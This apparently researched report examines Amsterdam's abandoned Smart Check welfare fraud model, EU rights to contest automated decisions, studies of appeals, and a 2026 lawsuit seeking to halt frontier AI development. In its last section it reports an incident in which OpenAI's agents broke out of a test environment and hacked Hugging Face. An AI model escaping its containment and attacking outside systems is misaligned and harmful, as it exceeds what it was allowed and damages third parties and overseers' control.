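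The fullest account, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. Lighthouse acknowledges in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that this required some trust, and that the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

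### Purpose and design

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, since people who receive too much have to pay it back.

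The city also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check could flag applications but could not deny anyone money. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate if the flag seemed justified, and a third would make the final decision. Staff could also refer applications the model had not flagged.

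The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. It was an explainable boosting machine, so people could see how each input affected the score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. But any input can be a proxy to some extent. For example, if recent migrants had moved more often than other people, the number of addresses would partly indicate who was a migrant.

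The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", far above the share of people caseworkers normally flagged, which was about 7 percent. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If staff had been too quick to apply the label to one group, the model could learn to do the same.

### Measuring false flags

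In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

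"More likely to wrongly flag" can mean several things. The table applies Lighthouse's percentages for the original model to 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Did not merit investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
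| Wrong flags as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Human experts judged that about half the applications in these data merited investigation, so the figures are useful for comparing the groups but not for estimating an ordinary applicant's risk.

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first and third percentages, and against Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose the first, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share, because being investigated without cause is harmful and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It thought that choosing the second would put too much weight on the model's efficiency.

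The city's measure still allows unequal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 137 non-Dutch applicants instead of 177 and caught the same cases. The two groups would then be equal by the city's measure, but the model would still flag 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 26 percent of such Dutch applicants. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong would also grow, from 6 to 12 percentage points.

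When the true rate of problems differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't make all the measures equal at once, but a more accurate one can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. None of the measures settles whether a model is lawful. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

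### Reweighting the data

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which gives some training cases more influence than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as worth investigating. Counting each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 brings both groups to about 50. The remaining cases get the opposite adjustment. This weakens the link the model can learn between inputs associated with migration and being worth investigating.

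The city adjusted its weights in the same directions, and the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse found that full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than others, were now at a greater disadvantage.

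Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages could hide bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 percent of migrant women and 10 percent of migrant men, but 10 percent of non-migrant women and 20 percent of non-migrant men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 15 percent for migrants, non-migrants, women and men, so testing nationality and gender separately would show no bias.

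### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023 (sources disagree about the exact dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The journalists report that the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases reversed those in the first test. While preparing the model, the city had found that caseworkers' own errors also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

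The city's project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam, by contrast, describes the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is better supported, because Lighthouse published its data and code while the overview gives no figures. But the comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts. Lighthouse explains that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two, but the joint investigation describes a human reviewing the same applications. A better trial would have had caseworkers and the model screen every application separately. Investigators who didn't know the source of each flag could then have checked the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest.

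"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged as well as on the 22 percent gap. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, a rate 22 percent higher for women. Even if the model treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the percentage gap would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

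The model probably flagged too many cases because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, which tends to make a model overestimate how many are suspicious elsewhere. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but found the reversal of the biases harder to explain.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model if a pilot had shown enormous bias. The city council endorsed his decision the following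 April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### The Participation Council's objections

City staff first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. "Everyone was against it," says Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the council advised the city to stop.

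A better model could have resolved some of the council's objections. Council members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and the city removed age and several other inputs. Council members also feared bias, which more careful design and testing might have prevented.

Their proportionality objection is only partly about the model's quality. The council pointed out that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, or 30 in every 1,000. A model that caught 24 of these and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would flag about 73 applications, two thirds of them wrongly. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so more of its flags could have been justified. Greater accuracy would reduce the number of wrong flags, but the city would still be scoring the personal data of about 970 people who had not committed fraud to find 30 who had.

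Greater accuracy would not address the objection that the city was using algorithms on residents without democratic control. The Participation Council could only advise. The elected city council heard about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work, and council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that it was "being informed" rather than asked. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, worried that officials could hide behind the technology when someone tried to correct a mistake. Even with a more accurate model, people affected by mistakes would need a way to get an answer, which is also a matter of legal rights.

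Van der Vliet and other advocates also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more concerned that benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, that recipients had to document every relevant change in their lives, and that the city distrusted recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a system could use much the same methods as Smart Check, but recipients would be far more likely to support its purpose.

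De Koning doubts that the Participation Council would have approved Smart Check in any form, because its members had strong feelings about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but an objection to a practice can be reasonable even if no technical improvement would satisfy it. Future applicants whom an accurate model would have spared a home visit also had an interest in the decision. The city abolished the council in 2024 by repealing the ordinance that had established it (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024).

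### Whether the model worked

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that people who debate the ethics of AI systems too often assume the systems work. Research on fairness, for example, often looks for the best balance between fairness and accuracy, as if the original model were at least useful. A product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its harms, and outsiders can often show that it doesn't work more easily than they can settle a dispute about values.

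Raji and colleagues examined 283 reported AI failures from 2012 to 2021. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals by their faces. Others had faulty designs, failed when conditions changed, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The cases came from a database of incidents and controversies, so they show how AI systems fail but not how often. AI has improved greatly since then, but a more advanced model would not by itself fix Amsterdam's labels, which recorded its own staff's opinions.

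A bias test can't replace a test of usefulness. A lottery that picked 7 percent of applicants for investigation would flag every group at about the same rate, but it wouldn't help find mistakes. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a similar gap in hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product can identify good employees.

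Amsterdam did better than this, because it made effectiveness one of the two main criteria for the pilot and stopped when the results were poor. Earlier tests had been encouraging on accuracy and bias, so without a live pilot the city might well have put the model into permanent use. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks it as "out of use" but still lists fairer treatment and better screening than staff as advantages.

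### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Against Predictive Optimization* that some models would be hard to justify even if their developers tested them carefully. Predictive optimization is their term for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis, such as a court tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. They found 47 possible cases in news reports, research papers and other sources, and studied eight in detail.

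They identified seven recurring flaws:

- Even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The thing a model predicts may differ from what people care about.
- The training data may not resemble the cases the model will face.
- People's futures are hard to predict.
- Error rates may differ between groups in ways that adjusting the algorithm can't fix.
- Giving people a proper way to challenge decisions costs much of the money that automation was meant to save.
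- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the burden is on developers to justify them, not on critics to show that each one is harmful. They dropped that phrase from the summary of the version published in 2024, where they write that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms".

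Smart Check is a borderline case under the definition, which excludes models that learn to imitate past human judgments, such as essay graders. Smart Check learned which applications investigators had considered suspicious. It also assessed applications already submitted, so the difficulty of predicting someone's future applies less. De Zwart's complaint that the city was judging people's "future behavior" seems partly mistaken for the same reason. One could still say the model predicted what a future investigation would find.

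Several of the other flaws clearly apply. The city cared about wrongful payments and debt, but the model learned to predict a label. Its training cases were unlike ordinary applications. Even a correct flag could lead to the wrong response, since someone who has misunderstood the form may need help filling it in rather than an investigation.

Wang and colleagues hold a system to a higher standard when the decision-maker is a government, the person has no alternative, the consequences are severe, and the system imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity. Smart Check met all these conditions, although the human checks after each flag made its consequences less severe. By this standard, de Koning's admission that the city couldn't rule out discrimination was a good reason to stop.

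Wang and colleagues also suggest alternatives, including simple rules and partial lotteries. Amsterdam could, for instance, publish a rule that it checks every application in which the stated savings don't match the bank statement. Applicants would understand why the city had picked them and could avoid the problem next time. The city could also check a small random sample, which would show how common mistakes are but probably require more unnecessary checks for each mistake found. Rules and random checks can be unfair or wasteful too, but people can debate them before anyone uses them.

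### The bias of caseworkers

After stopping the model, the city went back to caseworkers, whose screening was also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says that many of the criticisms of the model also apply to caseworkers, and that returning to the old process was itself a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

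Human decisions are also harder to audit than a model's. A tester can change one detail in thousands of applications, run the model again and see which scores change. Caseworkers may remember an earlier version of an application, have a bad day, or behave differently because they know someone is testing them. The city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it wanted a standard for judging Smart Check. If abandoning models also means abandoning such measurements, some discrimination will continue unnoticed.

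This is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that the city should have kept the model. The pilot gave no good evidence that Smart Check was fairer or more effective than the people it would have replaced. A model also applies the same mistake to everyone, while a caseworker's prejudice affects only their own files, though colleagues with the same training may share it. Van der Vliet agrees that the existing process discriminates and says the Participation Council had always said so, which is consistent with objecting to the model.

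The city could also have kept testing the model by scoring applications in the background, without letting the scores affect anyone. Auditors could then have examined the cases where the model and caseworkers disagreed, which would have helped them find errors by both. This would not have answered the objection to processing so much personal data.

An audit has to cover what happens after the model flags an applicant, as well as the flag itself. Narayanan argues that fairness depends on the whole decision-making process, not the algorithm alone. He cites research on Kentucky, where risk scores for defendants benefited white people more than Black people, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges elsewhere. In Amsterdam, two applicants with the same score could have been treated very differently if one investigator asked for a missing document and another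 visited the applicant's home. *Applied and Filtered (2026)*, which follows five years of real decisions through a public employment agency, notes that evidence of how such systems behave in practice is still limited.

By October 2020, Amsterdam's city council had asked how the welfare department prevented bias in handling applications, according to a letter from Gemeente Amsterdam (2020). After Smart Check, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

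## The right to contest an automated decision

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could advise the city against Smart Check but could not make it reconsider. European law gives people more power once an organisation has used a computer to decide something important about them. That power comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 bans some automated decisions and lets people contest others.

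The article applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone solely by automated processing and the decision has legal effects on her or affects her about as seriously. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let her get human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

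These rights don't depend on how well the system performs. A lender whose model is right 99 percent of the time has the same duties as one whose model is right 70 percent of the time. The GDPR's preamble calls for sound statistical methods and as few errors as possible, but a low error rate doesn't remove the right to contest a decision.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A company can have an employee approve each result, or sell its scores to another company that makes the final decision.

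### SCHUFA and the credit score

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the sale of scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

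OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself count as an automated decision.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU judges also worried that people would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally couldn't, even if it had to.

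The ruling gave OQ a way to hold SCHUFA itself to Article 22, which prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies. It did not get her a loan, and SCHUFA told the court that it had already erased the disputed score. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provided an exception.

The meaning of "strongly" in the ruling is also open to argument. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies strongly on the score. If a bank combines the score with an interview and often lends to people with low scores, SCHUFA has a much better argument that the bank makes the decision.

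### Dun & Bradstreet and the explanation

OQ's dispute over which company had made a decision was followed by an Austrian case about what a company must tell someone who wants to contest one. A mobile phone company refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was good.

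According to a CJEU press release, an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK then had to go to another court to enforce the decision, and that court asked the CJEU what the agency had to do.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A general description of how credit scores work would not be enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the explanation must also cover any discrepancy between the real result and the one the agency reported to CK.

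Handing over the algorithm isn't enough either, because few people could understand it. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the judges suggested a company could show how much the result would have changed with different data. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if it had not recorded an unpaid bill from 2021. If she did pay that bill, she knows what to dispute.

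Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold everything from CK just by calling it a trade secret. It had to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interest against the company's. CK, like OQ, did not win the contract she wanted, but she gained a right to an explanation specific enough to dispute.

The GDPR text applied in both rulings has not changed. In October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on amending the regulation, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

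### Purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems largely by their use. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions described in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider of a program that ranks films for viewers has few duties. A program that uses the same method is "high-risk" if its provider sells it for ranking job applicants, because Annex III lists recruitment along with uses such as credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits.

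One part of the Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 5 bans some uses outright. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and police may not use it to predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. Performance did influence the drafting of the emotion detection ban, since the Act's preamble expresses serious doubts about the underlying science, but the ban applies however accurate the system is.

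The newest bans separate capability from purpose even more clearly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended Article 5 to ban AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Its preamble states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images. A company may not sell a system intended to make the banned material. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without major modification, unless the company has built in reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to make such material.

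Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* lists these organisations as public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. They must describe who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. Amsterdam would have had to carry out this assessment for a system like Smart Check, but Article 27 doesn't require the city to get the consent of the people assessed.

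Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision. But it doesn't give people a right to a review, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Its practical effect is therefore likely to be limited, according to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc.

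The Omnibus also changed the timetable. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Provision | Content | Position |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation, human review and a right to contest fully automated decisions | In force |
| AI Act, Article 3 | Definition of intended purpose | In force |
| AI Act, Article 5, original bans | Banned uses such as emotion detection at work | In force since February 2025 |
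| AI Act, Article 5, new bans | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Assessment of effects on rights | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of decisions that use high-risk systems | Not postponed, but its present effect is uncertain |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the dates for the new bans and for the systems in Annex III. Under European Union rules, a high-risk system already on the market can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a later, final deadline of August 2030.

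It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 has passed, and the Omnibus did not delay the chapter that contains the article. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that the right covers no systems until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

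This matters most to people whose cases were decided by a human with a machine's help. If a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, the applicant can already demand human review under Article 22 of the GDPR. If an employee considers the software's recommendation before refusing the loan, Article 22 may not apply, and the applicant may have to wait another year for a clear right to an explanation.

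### Errors and power

One reason to let people contest automated decisions is that they have information the system lacks. An applicant may see immediately that a debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name. An organisation can also learn from appeals where its system goes wrong, if it keeps track of them.

This reason gets weaker as the system improves. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and a fifth of them appeal. Wrongly refused people are no more likely to appeal than the rest. Reviewers overturn 80 percent of the wrong refusals they see and 5 percent of the right ones.

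| Wrong refusals among 1,000 | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 | about 2 | about 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

By this count, appeals remove more mistakes than they add when a tenth of the refusals are wrong, but add more than they remove when only one in a hundred is wrong. If the system is perfect, every successful appeal is a mistake. A lender could improve these figures with better reviewers, but even reviewers who never erred would have nothing to correct if the system made no mistakes.

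Another reason is that people are owed a say over power that others use on them. The philosopher Philip Pettit develops this idea in *Republicanism* (1997), which defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if he can interfere in your choices as he pleases, whether or not he does. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but still lives at the master's mercy. Pettit accepts that a government can't get everyone's consent to every decision. He argues that people must instead be able to contest decisions effectively, so that those in power have to take account of their interests and opinions.

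T. M. Scanlon starts from justification instead. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A benefit to the majority doesn't automatically justify an act, because each person affected can raise her own objection. Scanlon also describes reasons for wanting to make a choice oneself that have nothing to do with getting the best result. A man may want to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even if an expert would pick one she liked more.

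Neither book is about AI, but both arguments apply to a perfectly accurate system. Suppose a lender's model identifies exactly the people who will fail to repay. A woman who is turned down can't say the prediction was wrong, but she can still object that the lender used her medical records, or that it refuses people who will default only because they are about to fall ill. Better predictions wouldn't resolve these objections, because they concern the rule and the lender's power to impose it.

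A defender of the system could make the example harder by supposing that the rule is also fair. Under Scanlon's argument, she then has less to complain about, because the lender can offer a justification she has no good reason to reject, though it still has to offer it to her. Pettit's argument is weakened less, since the lender could change the rule tomorrow and she could not stop it. Courts follow a similar principle when they hear a defendant who was filmed committing the crime.

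The argument from power is also limited, because it supports giving people a say but not necessarily giving each of them an individual appeal. If the lender's model is nearly perfect and reviewers are fallible, a say in which data the lender may use and whom it may refuse could be worth more than a review of every refusal.

### Experiments with appeals

Most experiments on appeals measure whether people consider a process fair, not whether it corrects mistakes. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), by Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, reports a large online experiment on decisions to remove or restrict users on social media. The experiment compared several kinds of appeal with having no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decision and how much control they felt they had.

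None of the appeal designs improved any of these four ratings. In their written appeals, participants disputed the particular decision, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and inconsistency in the whole system. A request that a moderator reconsider one post can't resolve most of those complaints, which may partly explain why the ratings didn't improve.

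Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more favourable result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They showed 267 people scenarios about loan decisions with high or low stakes, and varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. Explanations raised people's ratings of how fairly the lender had informed them, and the ability to contest raised their ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

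That last finding raises doubts about laws that rely on a human in the loop, but it doesn't prove that oversight is useless. With 267 people spread over many versions of the scenario, the study could have missed a small effect. Participants also judged oversight from a description, so they couldn't see whether the human caught anything. In their comments, some wanted more human involvement and others feared it would slow the decision.

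The two studies differ in so many ways that it is unclear why contestability helped in one and not the other. People may expect less from Facebook than from a bank. The loan study also measured opinions of the procedure separately, and an appeal is most likely to affect those opinions.

*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested a stronger power than appeal. Groups in a laboratory saw how an algorithm had divided goods among them and could then change the division together. Explaining the algorithm's standards did not by itself make the result seem fairer, and explaining the outcome sometimes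 made it seem less fair. The outcome consistently seemed fairer when people could change it.

An older experiment gives reason for caution about all such ratings. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, set 179 students a work goal. Some students gave their opinion before the researchers set the goal, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some never gave it. Those who spoke beforehand rated the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

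This may be evidence that people value being heard for its own sake, as Scanlon's argument would suggest. It is also evidence that an organisation can make people feel better with an appeal that changes nothing. Fairness ratings can't distinguish the two, so researchers also need to count how many decisions change and assess whether they should have.

### Slow, unequal and sometimes empty

OQ waited more than five years after her complaint for the CJEU's ruling, which did not end her case. Few people can wait that long for a loan, a job or a place to live. Even a two-week review is too slow when a platform removes someone's post about the next day's election.

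Appeals also help only those who make them. The research organisation KFF (2025) found that private Medicare insurers in the United States denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and 81.7 percent of those appeals at least partly succeeded. People as well as software made these decisions, and some appeals succeeded because a doctor supplied a missing document.

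About 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. They were probably better founded on average than those that were appealed, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But if a tenth of them were wrong, there would be about 280,000 wrong denials, nearly as many as the 306,000 successful appeals. The figures don't show who didn't appeal. People who are ill, busy, unsure of the language or afraid of officials probably appeal less often than confident people with time to spare.

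The most damaging objection is that review can be a formality. A reviewer with three minutes per case and a score on the screen will usually agree with the score. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. He thinks the policies make matters worse, because human approval lends legitimacy to a faulty system. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, similarly warns that without clear guidelines the right to explanation in Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation".

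Better design can partly answer each objection. An organisation can delay the effect of a decision until the review is over, or set a deadline after which the person wins automatically. These measures work well for decisions to cut off a benefit, where waiting costs the state some money, but badly for decisions to remove a post that incites violence.

An organisation can help people who don't appeal by rechecking a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If many of them contain the same kind of mistake, the organisation can reopen every similar case. BEUC recommends that organisations explain serious decisions without waiting for a request, and promptly give reasons if they refuse to explain. It also wants people to be able to complain to a regulator if an explanation is unsatisfactory. A trade union or consumer group could bring a complaint for many people at once, which would help those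 who don't want to face an official alone.

Ritual reviews are harder to prevent. Reviewers can judge the case before they see the machine's score, and managers can publish how often reviews change the result. A reversal rate near zero would suggest either an excellent system or a useless review, and outsiders could check a sample to find out which. But none of this would satisfy the participants in Vaccaro's experiment who objected to automated moderation itself. In a later study, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro and other colleagues held design workshops with people from communities that had experienced trouble with moderation. One of their main proposals was to give such communities representation in how the system works, beyond the ability to appeal its results.

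### A suit against the next models

Some people object to building a system at all, whatever it decides. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

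The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems, with no realistic plan for preventing disaster. They cite an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also quote the companies' leaders on the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

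Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, describes the requested order, which would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out that people could keep using today's chatbots.

A better system would weaken most complaints about automated decisions, but it would strengthen this one, because the plaintiffs fear capability itself. OQ could ask for another look at her score, but an appeal is no use after a catastrophe, so in the plaintiffs' view people must be able to object before the companies train the model.

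The four nonprofits behind the suit don't represent everyone with a stake in the outcome, including patients who might benefit from drugs that a better model would help discover. An order would bind only five companies, and the Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation for fear of falling behind China. Someone would also have to define "more capable". A different harness can raise a model's score a lot, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so a company could improve its results without training a new model. The judge would have to decide whether that broke the order.

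The nonprofits could reply that lawmakers have had years to give the public a say and have not. States have also turned to the courts. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight states sued to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida made its request, which was still pending in mid-November, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.
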